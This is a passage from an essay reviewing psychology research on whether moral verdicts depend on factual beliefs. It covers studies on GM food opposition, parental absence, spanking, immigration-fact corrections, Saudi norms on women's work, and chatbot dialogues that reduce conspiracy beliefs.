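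A voter can also be told something without coming to believe it. If he hears the figure of 0.03 and decides that the researcher works for the industry, his belief hasn't changed, so we can't tell from his unchanged verdict whether the belief supports it or only defends it.

Finally, the test concerns what a verdict depends on now, which may differ from what produced it. Disgust can outlast the false belief that caused it. A belief that began as a rationalisation can also become a premise the verdict depends on. A woman who disapproves of a neighbour for leaving a child in a car may come to think it is dangerous because she disapproves. Years later the danger may be her only objection, and she would change her mind if someone showed her the accident figures.

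### Why a correlation doesn't settle the matter

The easiest way to look for operative premises is to ask people what they believe and what they condemn, and see whether the answers correlate. They nearly always do, but there are several possible reasons.

In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, 60 think a practice is dangerous and 40 think it is safe. Of the 60, 54 support a ban, while only 8 of the 40 do. The ban therefore has a clear majority of 62, and belief and verdict are strongly correlated. These results could arise either because the belief caused the verdict or because the verdict caused the belief. Suppose everyone then learns that the practice is safe. If the belief caused the verdict, the 60 should come to resemble the 40, of whom 20% support a ban, and total support should fall from 62 to about 20. If the verdict caused the belief, all 62 should still support the ban.

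A third factor could produce the correlation. People who distrust large companies may think that a company's product is dangerous and also want the government to ban it, without either view causing the other. Adding survey questions helps only if the researcher thinks to ask about the right factors. To find out whether the belief affects the verdict or the verdict affects the belief, researchers have to change one and see whether the other changes.

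### Changing the fact and watching the verdict

In *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments*, the developmental psychologist Cecilia Wainryb (1991) studied what she called informational assumptions, the beliefs about how the world works that people bring to a moral question. In one of her examples, a father spanks a child for misbehaving. Someone may accept this because they assume that children learn from a spanking, or condemn it because they assume that children don't. Wainryb had people judge such acts, then asked them to suppose that the opposite assumption was true and judge again.

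Their judgments of spanking tended to change with the assumption about how children learn, although they still thought it wrong to hurt someone for no good reason. Their verdicts therefore seem to have depended on that belief. A person who approves of spanking and a person who condemns it may largely agree about when hurting someone is justified.

Turiel's study of physicians supports the same conclusion, since fewer of them endorsed deceiving the insurer when the patient's condition was less serious. This is good evidence that facts can change verdicts, but participants in both studies were simply given the facts. Nobody had to give up a belief they had held for years or shared with their friends. A father who spanks his children might agree that spanking would be wrong if it taught them nothing, and then reject every study with that finding.

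### Changing the verdict and watching the belief

Ashley Thomas, Kyle Stanford and Barbara Sarnecka ran the experiment in the other direction. In the six studies of *No Child Left Alone* (2016), they asked online participants how much danger a child was in while a parent was away for less than an hour. In one story, a ten-month-old sleeps for 15 minutes in a cool car in a gym's underground garage. In another, mentioned in *Don't leave your kids near judgmental strangers*, a two-and-a-half-year-old stays home for 20 minutes with a snack and the film *Frozen*.

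The researchers kept each child's situation the same and varied only the reason for the parent's absence. In one version a car hits the mother and briefly knocks her unconscious. In the others she has gone to work, to volunteer for a charity, to relax or to meet a lover. Participants thought the child was in more danger when the mother had left on purpose, and in the most danger when she was with her lover.

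Participants thought all the situations were dangerous. According to UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016), the average rating was about 7 out of 10 and the most common was 10. The journal later published a *Correction* to the study, so it is safer to rely on the direction of the differences than on the exact averages in the first reports.

Participants thought that a child was safer alone when a car had hit the mother than when she had left to meet a lover. They might have reasoned that a woman who leaves her baby to meet a lover is careless in other ways, and so more likely to have left the baby in an unlocked car. But a mother who plans to leave can hand over a phone or go over the safety rules first, which a mother who has just been hit by a car cannot do. Participants also treated a father's absence for work more like an accident than they did a mother's,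 and it is hard to see why the parent's sex would affect the child's safety.

The effect grew when participants could first say separately whether the mother had done wrong. The researchers had expected it to shrink, because people who had already stated their disapproval might keep it out of the danger rating. A writer for Econlib (2016) compares the effect to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls answering an easier question. On this account, people who don't know the risk work out whether they disapprove and report that as the risk.

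Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, found the same pattern with more serious subjects. The more inherently immoral people thought an act was, the less they expected it to do any good and the more harm they expected from it. This held both for artificial dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several and for real policies. In their third study, people read an essay about whether capital punishment is right or wrong in itself. The essays contained no information about its effects, but they changed readers' beliefs about its harms and benefits.

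Liu and Ditto think that people find it uncomfortable to believe that a policy is wrong but works, or that it is right but does damage, so they adjust their factual beliefs to remove the conflict. The adjustment was strongest in people with strong moral convictions and in those who said they knew a lot about the topic. If this is right, the probability in the threshold model isn't always an independent input, because a person may start with the verdict and then settle on a probability that supports it.

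Sometimes people accept a fact but don't use it. Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan (2016) found that people generally think an animal's intelligence matters a great deal to how we should treat it. When they gave participants information about the intelligence of tapirs, pigs and an invented species, it affected moral concern for the tapirs and the invented animals, but not for the pigs. The obvious difference is that people eat pigs. Perhaps many participants already had settled views about pigs, and so learned less from a description than they would have about a tapir. Still, participants seem to have relied on the same kind of fact when judging an animal none of them ate, but not when judging one that many of them did.

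None of this shows that the beliefs are mere rationalisations. Thomas and her colleagues showed that disapproval raises people's estimates of the danger, but they didn't test whether telling people the true danger made the disapproval go away. Someone might disapprove, come to think the child is at risk as a result, and then disapprove more because of the risk. Correcting the estimate would then remove part of the disapproval, perhaps enough to stop the person from calling the police.

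### Genetically modified food

Scientists make genetically modified food by altering the genes of a plant or animal directly, for example so that tomatoes stay fresh longer. In a 2015 Pew survey, 37% of the American public thought it was safe to eat, compared with 88% of the members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association had stated in 2012 that such food is no riskier than food from conventionally bred crops. Most people who call it unsafe are probably factually mistaken, though a cautious person could reply that people had been eating it for only about twenty years. It would be natural to think that their opposition depends on this mistake.

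Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, argue that most opponents of genetic modification don't base their opposition on the facts they give for it. In 2013 they surveyed a sample that matched the American population in age, gender and income. After they removed people who failed attention checks or contradicted themselves, 803 remained. Of these, 515 (64%) opposed genetically modifying plants and animals, and 366 of those opponents (71%) agreed that it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The paper calls these people absolutists. Later work uses the more exact term *consequence-insensitive* for people who hold that a practice should be banned whatever its risks and benefits.

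Even if we take every answer literally, correction could still have ended the majority. The 366 were only 46% of the sample. The other 149 opponents did not say they would ignore the risks and benefits, and if all of them had changed their minds, opponents would no longer have been a majority.

Scott and colleagues traced the opposition largely to disgust. Participants imagined someone eating genetically modified food and rated their disgust from 1 to 9. Consequence-insensitive opponents averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions among people who perceived the same risks and benefits, although perceived risk was a much stronger predictor. The researchers suspect that disgust also partly causes the perceived risk.

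Scott and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 355 online workers, some of whom rated ten arguments for modified food before answering the questions about a ban. Two of the arguments described large benefits to the world's poor, including the prevention of blindness. Among those who answered before seeing the arguments, 35% were consequence-insensitive, compared with 29% of those who answered afterwards. The researchers report that this difference was not statistically reliable and conclude that the arguments did not reliably shift opposition. But the pilot was too small to show that the arguments don't work. With fewer than 200 people in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a small rise to a fall of about 16 points, which would be nearly half of the 35%.

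### Two objections from perceived harm

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein obtained the data and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In *No Absolutism Here* (2016), they argue that people condemn modified food because they think it is harmful. They looked for an anti-GM pamphlet, book or website that condemned the technology while admitting its benefits, but found none.

The reanalysis suggests that consequence-insensitive opponents do not ignore harm, because their views on regulation were related to the risks they perceived. Perceived risk predicted those views better among them than among other opponents, with standardised coefficients of 0.56 and 0.41 respectively. (A standardised coefficient measures how far one answer moves with another when the remaining answers are held fixed.) The coefficient for disgust among the consequence-insensitive was only 0.08, which was not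 statistically significant. Gray and Schein's claim that harm explains over 30 times as much as disgust comes from squaring the two coefficients for this group, which gives about 0.31 for perceived risk and less than 0.01 for disgust.

Comparing the squares is fair only when the two predictors are unrelated. People who find modified food disgusting also tend to think it is risky, and this method attributes nearly all of the overlap to risk. Dividing the overlap between the two predictors brings the ratio for the whole sample nearer to four to one, still in favor of perceived risk.

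The larger problem is that these are correlations again. Gray and Schein found that perceived risk and opposition go together most closely in the people with the strongest convictions. Seeing risk could have led these people to oppose, but we would expect the same result if they had started from a conviction and adjusted their view of the risks to match. Liu and Ditto found that beliefs in general line up with verdicts most closely in people with strong moral convictions.

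Their other argument is better. They ask whether child prostitution should be illegal however great its benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes, and nearly everyone also objects to it because of what it does to children. So someone can refuse to weigh benefits against a harm because the harm seems so bad. In the original survey, by Scott and colleagues, 72% of respondents wanted to ban fishing methods that kill dolphins whatever the risks and benefits, and presumably most of them objected because of the harm to the dolphins.

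Scott and colleagues could accept this, since they took their definition from research on protected values, which people refuse to trade for other goods. Someone can hold such a value while believing that violations do great harm. But then the verdict of the 71% who reject trade-offs may still depend on a factual premise. If the value they protect is people's health, they have no reason to object to a food that does people no harm.

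A second group of critics, led by the psychologist Edward Royzman, doubted that disgust was the right emotion. In *What lies beneath?*, Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) pointed out that people often use "disgusted" for anything they dislike, and that Scott and colleagues had not measured fear. In their own surveys, they asked 130 students whether unpleasant events, such as shaking a stranger's sweaty hand, made them gag, want to reprimand someone or feel creeped out. Three weeks after the last of these surveys, the students gave their views on new technologies in what looked like an unrelated study. For both modified food and other new technologies, the tendency to feel creeped out predicted wanting restrictions whatever the risks and benefits, while the tendency to gag did not.

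Most students in a follow-up survey understood "creeped out" as unease about a possible threat. Opposition based on such unease looks closer to a belief about danger than opposition based on disgust would, though a vague fear may not respond to evidence much better than disgust. The sample was small and came from a single university.

Royzman had earlier worked on the studies of Julie and Mark, in which people who seemed to condemn a harmless act turned out not to believe it was harmless. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* tests in five studies whether answers to the question about a ban are similarly misleading. Royzman and his co-authors report that most people who agreed with the statement either misunderstood it or could not validly answer it. When they clarified the question and screened out those who couldn't answer, the share of consequence-insensitive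 opponents fell almost to zero. They also helped opponents imagine a world in which modified food was safe and useful, and most said they would welcome it there.

This is the closest thing in the dispute to a direct use of the counterfactual test, and it suggests that for many opponents the danger is an operative premise. The screening needs care, though. People who can't set aside the belief that modified food is dangerous, even for a survey question, can't reliably report what they would think if it were safe. But they still vote, and they are probably the people a government leaflet is least likely to convince. Their belief in the danger may be fully operative and almost impossible to correct. Scott and colleagues would then be right that arguments about safety will fail, but wrong about the reason.

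### What people mean by "no matter the risks"

*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reports even higher figures from a more recent survey of 1,599 people, with nationally representative samples from France, Germany and the United States. The share of opponents who were consequence-insensitive was 93.1% in France, 87.4% in Germany and 81.3% in the United States.

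These are percentages of opponents. A 2019 conference presentation by the same researchers, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, gives figures for whole samples that produce almost exactly the same ratios. It probably draws on the same survey, which would mean the answers date from 2019 or earlier. Consequence-insensitive opponents made up about 85% of the French sample, 73% of the German and 53% of the American. If they all meant what they said, a majority in each country would want a ban even if everybody knew that the food was safe.

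One reason to doubt that opponents meant this literally is that supporters say similar things. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, surveyed 636 Germans, 76.1% of whom were opponents, and gave each side its own version of three uncompromising statements. One of the supporters' statements was that modified crops should be allowed "regardless of how great the risks and how small the benefits". On average, opponents agreed with 2.29 of their three statements and supporters with 1.42. Read literally, the supporters' statement would allow a crop that poisoned thousands of people and was of almost no use to anyone, and it is hard to believe that anybody holds that view. The supporters who agreed were more likely saying that they were firmly in favour and didn't expect any such crop.

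The same survey included a scenario in which a runaway train will kill five workers unless someone diverts it towards one. Two-thirds of the opponents of modified food found diverting the train acceptable. This group was willing to weigh one death against five, which makes it less likely that they reject all trade-offs about modified food on principle.

Inbar and Waldhof (2022), in *Mitigating consequence insensitivity for genetically engineered crops*, tested this more directly. They asked 3,025 Germans about a ban and then asked more specific questions. A large majority of opponents and a substantial minority of supporters said that risks and benefits were irrelevant to their view, but many of them then gave answers that didn't fit an unconditional ban or unconditional permission. Inbar and Waldhof conclude that the first answer expresses a strong moral belief and shouldn't be read as a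 literal policy. Their conclusion carries some weight because Inbar co-wrote the 2016 paper, which took the answers more literally.

In the three-country survey, consequence-insensitive opponents were less willing than other opponents to eat modified food and more willing to campaign against it. On the questions Inbar and colleagues used, they were also more likely to say that it would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it. They feel more strongly than other opponents and will presumably be harder to persuade.

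Even someone who means the answer literally has ruled out only facts about risks and benefits. Hicks (2016), in *No, psychologists haven't shown that GMO opponents don't care about evidence*, points out that people may object because consumers can't tell what they are eating, because a few corporations take most of the gains, or because industry controls the decisions. These objections still depend on facts, though not on the total harm or benefit. Someone who objects to corporate control might think differently about a seed that a public institute gives away to poor farmers. Hicks complains that the 2016 survey had no question about people's reasons, so its results couldn't show which facts might matter to them.

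In *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods*, the philosopher Gary Comstock separates objections to the possible harms of modified crops from objections to the process itself. He finds some merit in the former but no justification for the latter. Yet an objection to the process may also rest on a factual belief, such as the belief that genes never move between species in nature. In 2015 Tina Kyndt and colleagues reported that cultivated sweet potatoes contain genes that came naturally from a soil bacterium. Someone who objects on these grounds might take that finding seriously but remain unmoved by safety trials.

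There is a little evidence that the choice of argument matters. The 2019 presentation reports that 31% of consequence-insensitive opponents changed their minds after a "moral counter", compared with 9% to 18% after the other arguments, one of which concerned safety. These figures are only suggestive, because the slides don't describe the arguments in detail or show how many people would have changed their answers without any argument. Still, it seems wrong to say that argument can't change these people's minds when nearly a third of them, having said that no fact about risk would move them, changed their minds for some other reason.

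### Asking, supposing and correcting

Asking people whether their verdict depends on a fact is easy, even with large samples. It shows how strongly they hold the verdict and how they want others to see it. It doesn't predict well what they would do with new information, because people often don't know what their judgments are based on and aren't good at predicting how they would react to circumstances they find hard to imagine. The Florida residents who said they would support rules on sex offenders without evidence that the rules work were answering this kind of question. Some would no doubt have stuck to their answer, but others may have been expressing how they felt about the crime.

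Having people suppose that a fact is true, as in the work of Wainryb and Royzman, comes closer to the counterfactual test. Researchers can change one fact at a time, even when the true answer is unknown. But this method probably errs in the opposite direction from simply asking. An opponent can easily be reasonable about safe food in an imaginary world, especially with a researcher watching, but may be much less accommodating when a real shop starts to sell it.

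The remaining method is to correct the belief and see whether the verdict changes. In an *information experiment*, researchers give correct facts to a random part of a sample, then compare its views with those of the rest. Several teams have done this with immigration and the physical punishment of children. Because the groups are random, a difference between them is evidence that the information caused it. But the difference can understate the effect on people who believed the information. Suppose support for a ban is 10 points lower in the informed group, but only half of that group came to believe the new figure. If the information worked only through that belief, support fell by about 20 points among those who accepted it.

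If support doesn't fall at all, the premise may have been a rationalisation. People may also have disbelieved the figure, had a second reason that was enough on its own, or received a correction that left them on the same side of their threshold. The researcher can check for disbelief by asking again what they think the risk is. If they still say 0.30, they didn't believe the correction, and whether their verdict depends on the risk is still untested.

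## What happens to the verdict when the facts are corrected

To find out whether support for a ban depends on a false belief about danger, researchers ask people how dangerous the practice is, show a random half the correct figure, check that this changed their belief, and then ask everyone whether they support the ban.

The check on belief matters most when support for the ban doesn't change. If a correction works only by changing the belief, then

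change in verdict = change in belief × change in verdict per point of belief

Suppose the correction lowers the average estimate of the risk by 20 percentage points and support for the ban falls by 10, or half a point for each point the estimate drops. If people had doubted the figure and lowered their estimates by only 2 points, support would have fallen by 1 point at the same rate, which an ordinary survey can't detect. With 500 people in each group and opinion evenly divided, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 6 points. Unchanged support is therefore good evidence against the premise when belief has fallen a long way, but almost none when it has hardly changed.

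The equation also assumes that the correction affects the verdict only through the belief, which is often untrue. A leaflet about a danger also reminds people of the danger, and some participants guess what the researchers hope to hear and say it. Researchers can reduce these problems by reminding the control group of the topic too, asking again some weeks later, or giving people a chance to spend money on what they say they believe.

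### Physical punishment of children

Wainryb's participants tended to change their verdict on spanking when she asked them to suppose that children do, or do not, learn from it. Holden, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Research findings can change attitudes about corporal punishment*, gave people real findings. In one study, 118 adults without children read very brief summaries of research that links physical punishment to behaviour problems. Approval of physical punishment fell about equally among those who had to work actively with the summaries and those who only read them. There was no comparison group that didn't read the summaries, so some of the fall may have come from answering the same questions twice for researchers whose opinion was easy to guess.

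In a controlled study of 520 parents, approval fell among those who read the summaries and stayed the same among those who didn't. Holden and colleagues report a small to medium effect size of 0.40 for attitudes in both studies. A drop of 0.40 standard deviations would move a parent from the 50th percentile of approval to about the 34th.

According to Southern Methodist University, where Holden works, approval fell in about three-quarters of the non-parents and just under half of the parents. These shares probably overstate the effect, because some people give a lower answer the second time regardless of what they read in between. The comparison with the control group is better evidence, and so is the finding that parents who hadn't known about the research changed more than those who had. A parent who only wanted to please the researchers could have changed their answer whether or not they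 already knew about the research.

It is still uncertain whether these parents' approval depended on thinking that spanking is harmless. The reported effects are for approval and the intention to spank, so a parent whose approval didn't change may have rejected the research. Holden and colleagues expect little change from people who don't respect psychological research. A sceptical parent would also have some reason for doubt, since the summaries reported associations and parents presumably spank badly behaved children more often.

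*A Randomized Controlled Trial Examining the Efficacy of a Brief Online Intervention* (2025) extends this work to caregivers' use of spanking as well as their attitudes. The case for the intervention is partly that parents need information about safer and more effective discipline, which goes beyond correcting a belief about harm. A mother who learns that spanking does damage may keep doing it because she knows no other way to stop a tantrum, and a good alternative makes it easier for her to act on what she has learned.

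### The number of immigrants

Americans who overestimate the number of immigrants also tend to dislike immigration more. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, tested whether giving people the correct figure changes their attitudes. In seven survey experiments over 11 years, the correct figure lowered non-Hispanic Americans' estimates of the foreign-born population but did little to change their attitudes toward immigration.

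Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016) describe four of the experiments in a working paper with the same title. They tried to make the correction unobtrusive by putting it in a question about the news. They asked whether respondents had heard about a Census Bureau estimate that about 12 in every 100 people in the country were born abroad. Respondents then said how much legal immigration they wanted, from 1 (increase it a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot).

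In 2006, people who guessed the number and then read the correct one wanted less immigration than people who only guessed, with averages of 3.74 and 3.51. In 2008, the correct figure seemed to have the opposite effect, with averages of 3.53 for those who read it and 3.83 for those who guessed. Each result looks statistically credible on its own, so a researcher who ran only one of these experiments could have reached a confident conclusion in either direction. When Hopkins and colleagues combined two experiments from 2010, people who read the correct figure wanted slightly less immigration, by 0.10 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

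The correction also had no more effect on people who had guessed very high than on people who had been roughly right. If many people had based their views on the number, those with the largest errors should have changed their views most. Hopkins and colleagues suspect the reverse, that people give a high number because they dislike immigration. This would resemble the studies of children left alone, in which disapproval of the mother raised estimates of the danger.

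Another possibility is that people who guess 35% are partly describing what they see around them, which a national statistic doesn't change. But in another experiment, with 310 people, Hopkins and colleagues told some participants roughly how many immigrants lived in their own postal area, and this made no discernible difference either.

### Several facts at once

The number of immigrants may be the wrong fact to correct, because someone who worries about crime or unemployment learns nothing about either from it. Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020) therefore corrected five beliefs together in *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?* Participants estimated how many immigrants and how many undocumented immigrants live in the United States, and what proportions of immigrants are unemployed, in prison or unable to speak English. Half of them then saw each estimate next to the official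 figure. Their average guess for immigrant unemployment was about 24%, and the official figure was about 6%.

In an experiment with 1,193 Americans, the corrected group's views became more favourable by about 0.28 standard deviations on matters close to the five facts, such as whether immigrants commit more crime than citizens. Their general opinions of immigrants improved by 0.12. Their views on immigration policy improved by only 0.05, too little to distinguish from no change. In a similar experiment with 802 online workers, the changes were 0.37, 0.12 and 0.06.

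The effect shrinks as the questions move from facts towards policy. We would expect this if opinions about policy depend only partly on beliefs about immigrants. A voter can accept that immigrants rarely go to prison and still want fewer of them because housing is scarce, or because he liked his town as it was.

Most of the change came from Republicans and others who had started with negative views. Republicans had more room to change, though Grigorieff and colleagues had thought they might resist the figures. Four weeks later, 88% of the online workers answered again. The effect on beliefs had faded from 0.37 to 0.21, while the effect on policy views had grown from 0.06 to 0.12 and was now statistically significant. Perhaps people need time to work out what a fact implies for policy, though the growth is small enough to be chance. Politeness probably doesn't explain the lasting effects,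 since participants would have had to keep it up for a month.

People's actions changed less reliably. Participants who were given the correct facts were no more likely than the others to sign a real petition for more green cards, which allow immigrants to live permanently in the United States. Among online workers who could share a possible $10 prize with a pro-immigrant charity, the corrected group gave $0.42 more than the others, but the larger experiment found no clear difference. In that experiment, about 25% of participants said they had signed the petition, but only about 11% had. Some may have missed the confirmation email, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about all other self-reports in this literature.

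### A correction that hardly changed perceptions

In *Immigration and Redistribution*, Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva (2023) studied views on how much governments should tax the rich and help the poor, a verdict less directly tied to the facts. They surveyed 22,506 people in France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents in all six countries greatly overestimated the share of immigrants in the population. In Italy, the average guess was 26%, while the true share was 10%. Paying people for accurate answers did not improve their guesses, and those with the largest errors were the least willing to pay to learn the truth.

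Some respondents watched a short video about either the true number of immigrants or where they came from. Neither video increased support for redistribution. But the videos did little to change people's perceptions of immigrants, so we can't tell whether accurate perceptions would have changed their views on redistribution.

Alesina and colleagues also varied the order of the questions. When the immigration questions came first, people supported redistribution less and gave less to charity, even though they had learned nothing new. Any correction about immigrants also reminds people of immigrants, which can offset the effect of the fact itself. If the reminder lowers support for redistribution by 4 points and the fact raises it by 3, support falls by 1 point and the fact appears to have backfired.

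A third video told the story of a hard-working immigrant. It had a larger effect than the statistics, especially on support for immigration, but not enough to offset the effect of the reminder. That seems less surprising given that opposition to redistribution was most closely associated with the belief that immigrants take advantage of the welfare system, a belief that has little to do with how many immigrants there are or where they come from.

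### Changing the standard

A person who accepts a correction can keep the verdict by changing the value judgment it rests on. Suppose a man says that too many immigrants claim welfare. He thinks 40% do and that up to 20% would be acceptable. He then learns the true figure is 15%. By his own standard he should drop the complaint, but he may decide instead that anything above 10% is too much.

In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2024) tested the effect of correcting a factual belief on 962 Americans. Everyone learned that 8.6% of white Americans received food stamps, a government benefit for buying groceries. Participants guessed the figure for Mexican immigrants and said what share of these immigrants should be allowed to receive the benefit. The treatment group then learned that about 15% of Mexican immigrants received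 food stamps. The control group read only that more questions about Mexican immigrants were coming, so both groups were reminded of the topic.

After the correction, people who had guessed too high lowered their estimates, but they did not become detectably more favourable to immigration or to spending on food stamps. They also did not become more worried about immigrants' effect on culture, which would have given them another reason to keep the same verdict. When asked again what share of Mexican immigrants should be allowed food stamps, the corrected group gave a figure 2.8 percentage points lower than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The difference was clear only among the half of these people whose guesses had been furthest from the truth, who gave an average of about 34% with the correction and about 43% without it.

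Rovelo and colleagues hadn't planned to divide the sample this way, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions. They also made a typing error in their preregistration, the public record of predictions filed before data collection. They wrote that overestimators who received the correction "will decrease" but left out what would decrease.

Even the clear difference could arise without a change in anyone's standard. A woman may think that everybody who needs food stamps should get them. If she learns that fewer immigrants use them than she had thought, she may infer that fewer need them and give a lower figure. The lower average of 34% is also more than twice the true figure, so Mexican immigrants as a group already met it.

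This correction also probably shouldn't have changed many verdicts. Someone who objects that Mexican immigrants use food stamps more than white Americans do has just learned that he is right, since the rates are 15% for Mexican immigrants and 8.6% for white Americans. Rovelo and colleagues also counted only whether people wanted *more* immigration, so a participant who went from wanting a large cut to wanting no cut would count as unchanged.

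Frederik Jørgensen and Mathias Osmundsen had earlier reported something similar in Denmark, where people accepted correct figures about non-Western immigrants and then reinterpreted them to fit their existing opinions. People plausibly do this, but the American evidence for it is thin. They needn't be dishonest to do it, because few of us have a settled view about what percentage of a group can acceptably claim a benefit until we are asked in a survey.

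### Why the immigration results differ

Which fact a study corrected probably explains much of the difference. People who oppose immigration usually talk about crime, jobs, welfare or culture, and the studies that corrected only the number of immigrants changed views the least. Rovelo and colleagues name one notable exception to the weak results, an experiment in which Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth showed Americans research evidence that immigration had not harmed local workers' jobs or pay. The belief that it does is a common reason for opposing immigration, and support for immigration rose among those who saw the evidence.

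Correcting a relevant fact may not change the verdict. When Philipp Lergetporer and colleagues corrected Germans' beliefs about refugees' education, people worried less about the economic threat from refugees but did not view them more favourably overall, presumably because they had other reasons for their views.

Correcting a belief about risk may also leave a person's verdict unchanged if the true risk is still high enough for them to support it. Suppose 100 people support a restriction, all believing that some risk is 0.30, and all would drop their support if they believed it was zero. Suppose also that the risk levels at which they would change sides are spread evenly between 0 and 0.30. If they learn that the true risk is 0.15, only about 50 will change sides. The rest will still support the restriction with a more accurate belief about the risk, even though their support depends on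 it.

### Whether opponents accept basic wrongs

People in the immigration experiments were mistaken about how members of another group live, but people also make mistakes about what others consider right. Puryear, Kubin and colleagues (2024), in *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, found that American Democrats and Republicans overestimate how many of their opponents accept acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as child pornography and embezzlement. In one study, participants guessed, on average, that about 23% of opponents found such acts acceptable, compared with 13% of their own party. A 50-cent bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

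In a later experiment, 326 people expected to chat live with a political opponent called TeresaJ. Some learned that she condemned six of these wrongs, some that she condemned one, and the rest learned neither. Everyone then estimated how many people in her party accepted such wrongs, and rated the party on a dehumanisation scale, which measures how far people see others as less than fully human.

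Participants who learned about all six wrongs gave lower estimates than the control group of how many party members accepted basic wrongs (8.5% against 15.4%), and they dehumanised the party less (3.81 against 4.52). Those who learned about one wrong also dehumanised the party less than the control group did (3.93), although their estimates were about the same as the control group's.

So the estimate of how many opponents accept these wrongs can't be the only thing that mattered, and the equation at the start of this section doesn't hold here. One woman's opinions are poor evidence about tens of millions of people anyway. More likely, TeresaJ gave participants a decent person to picture when they thought about the other party. In a pilot study, 80% of participants predicted that such information would not change how people see an opponent.

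### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

Sometimes people are wrong about what the majority verdict is. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott brought 500 married men to a hotel in Riyadh in 2017, in groups of about 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their group had agreed. Psychologists call this "pluralistic ignorance", in which most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others reject it.

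Half of the men were then told how their group had answered. All the men next chose between a small gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the uninformed men, 23% chose the service, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among the informed men. The increase came from those who had underestimated the others' support. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. The study was too small to show whether more of the informed men's wives were working.

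Bursztyn and colleagues didn't ask the men for their own opinion a second time, so the experiment shows that their behaviour changed but not whether their verdict did. Most of the men already thought women should be allowed to work, and the correction probably changed how much disapproval they expected from others. Suppose one of these men values his wife's job at 3, and his shame would be 10 if everybody disapproved and proportionately less if fewer did. If he thinks 40% disapprove, he expects shame of 4, which outweighs the job, and she stays at home. Once he learns that only 13% disapprove, he expects shame of 1.3, and she can apply.

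*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely replicates the underestimate. But the pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's work affects their families, so Saudis may not misjudge every opinion on working women in the same way.

### Correction and conformity

Learning what other people do can also change someone's own verdict, though perhaps less often than we might fear. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs After Receiving Descriptive Norm Information* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,671 participants. Participants learned that either 20% or 80% of the people present were doing something such as talking in a library, cheating on a test or stealing a coworker's lunch. In five of the studies, they rated the behaviour before and after learning this.

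When participants learned that a bad behaviour was common, they came to think that other people approved of it more, by 0.81 standard deviations, and would consider it more moral, by 0.47. Their own judgment of how moral it was barely changed, by 0.007. When they learned that the behaviour was rare, they judged it slightly more harshly, by 0.08.

Personal moral judgments responded more to the figures when the behaviour broke a convention or was unfair than when it harmed someone. This makes sense, because talking in a library is wrong mainly because the other people there expect quiet. If 80% of them are talking and nobody minds, most of that reason is gone, and someone who stops objecting has corrected a mistake. But a coworker whose lunch is stolen is just as hungry if everyone in the office steals, so someone who comes to accept the theft because it is common has conformed rather than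 corrected a mistake.

When a moral verdict is partly about what other people think, changing it after learning their actual opinions is a correction. For example, someone who despises the other party for tolerating child pornography is making a claim about what its members think, and should give up that claim after learning that it is false.

Other people's moral opinions can also be evidence of facts we haven't observed. If most nurses on a ward think a treatment is cruel, they have probably seen things that a visitor hasn't, so a visitor who comes to agree with them may be responding sensibly to that evidence. We could test this by telling him that the nurses have seen no more than he has. If he changed his mind because he thought they had, he should go back to his earlier view. If he doesn't, he may be conforming, or he may trust their moral judgment more than his own.

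### Corrections from a chatbot

Unlike a printed statistic, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes earlier work by Thomas Costello and colleagues, in which a chatbot replied to people's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

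Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, applied the method to beliefs that people have long used to justify hatred. Their 1,224 American participants each believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Some discussed it with a version of the language model Claude instructed to debunk it, and the rest were in one of two control conditions. The debunking substantially reduced belief in the theories. Rand (2025), a co-author, also reports a fall in antisemitism in an announcement of the study, *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*.

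Of the chatbot studies, this one comes closest to a full information experiment on a moral attitude. If people cited the conspiracy theories only to defend a hatred they already had, as Smyth's account of prejudice suggests, we would expect the belief to weaken and the hatred to remain. Both fell, which suggests that the hatred rested partly on the belief for some of these people, unless a patient and courteous conversation improved their attitudes by itself.

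The same doubt applies more strongly to *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), which compares people before and after a conversation. Its 500 participants talked for ten minutes about environmental policy with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. Their beliefs about that party's attitudes became 0.46 standard deviations more accurate, and their feelings towards it became 0.37 standard deviations warmer. Democrats started with larger misperceptions and improved more on both measures.

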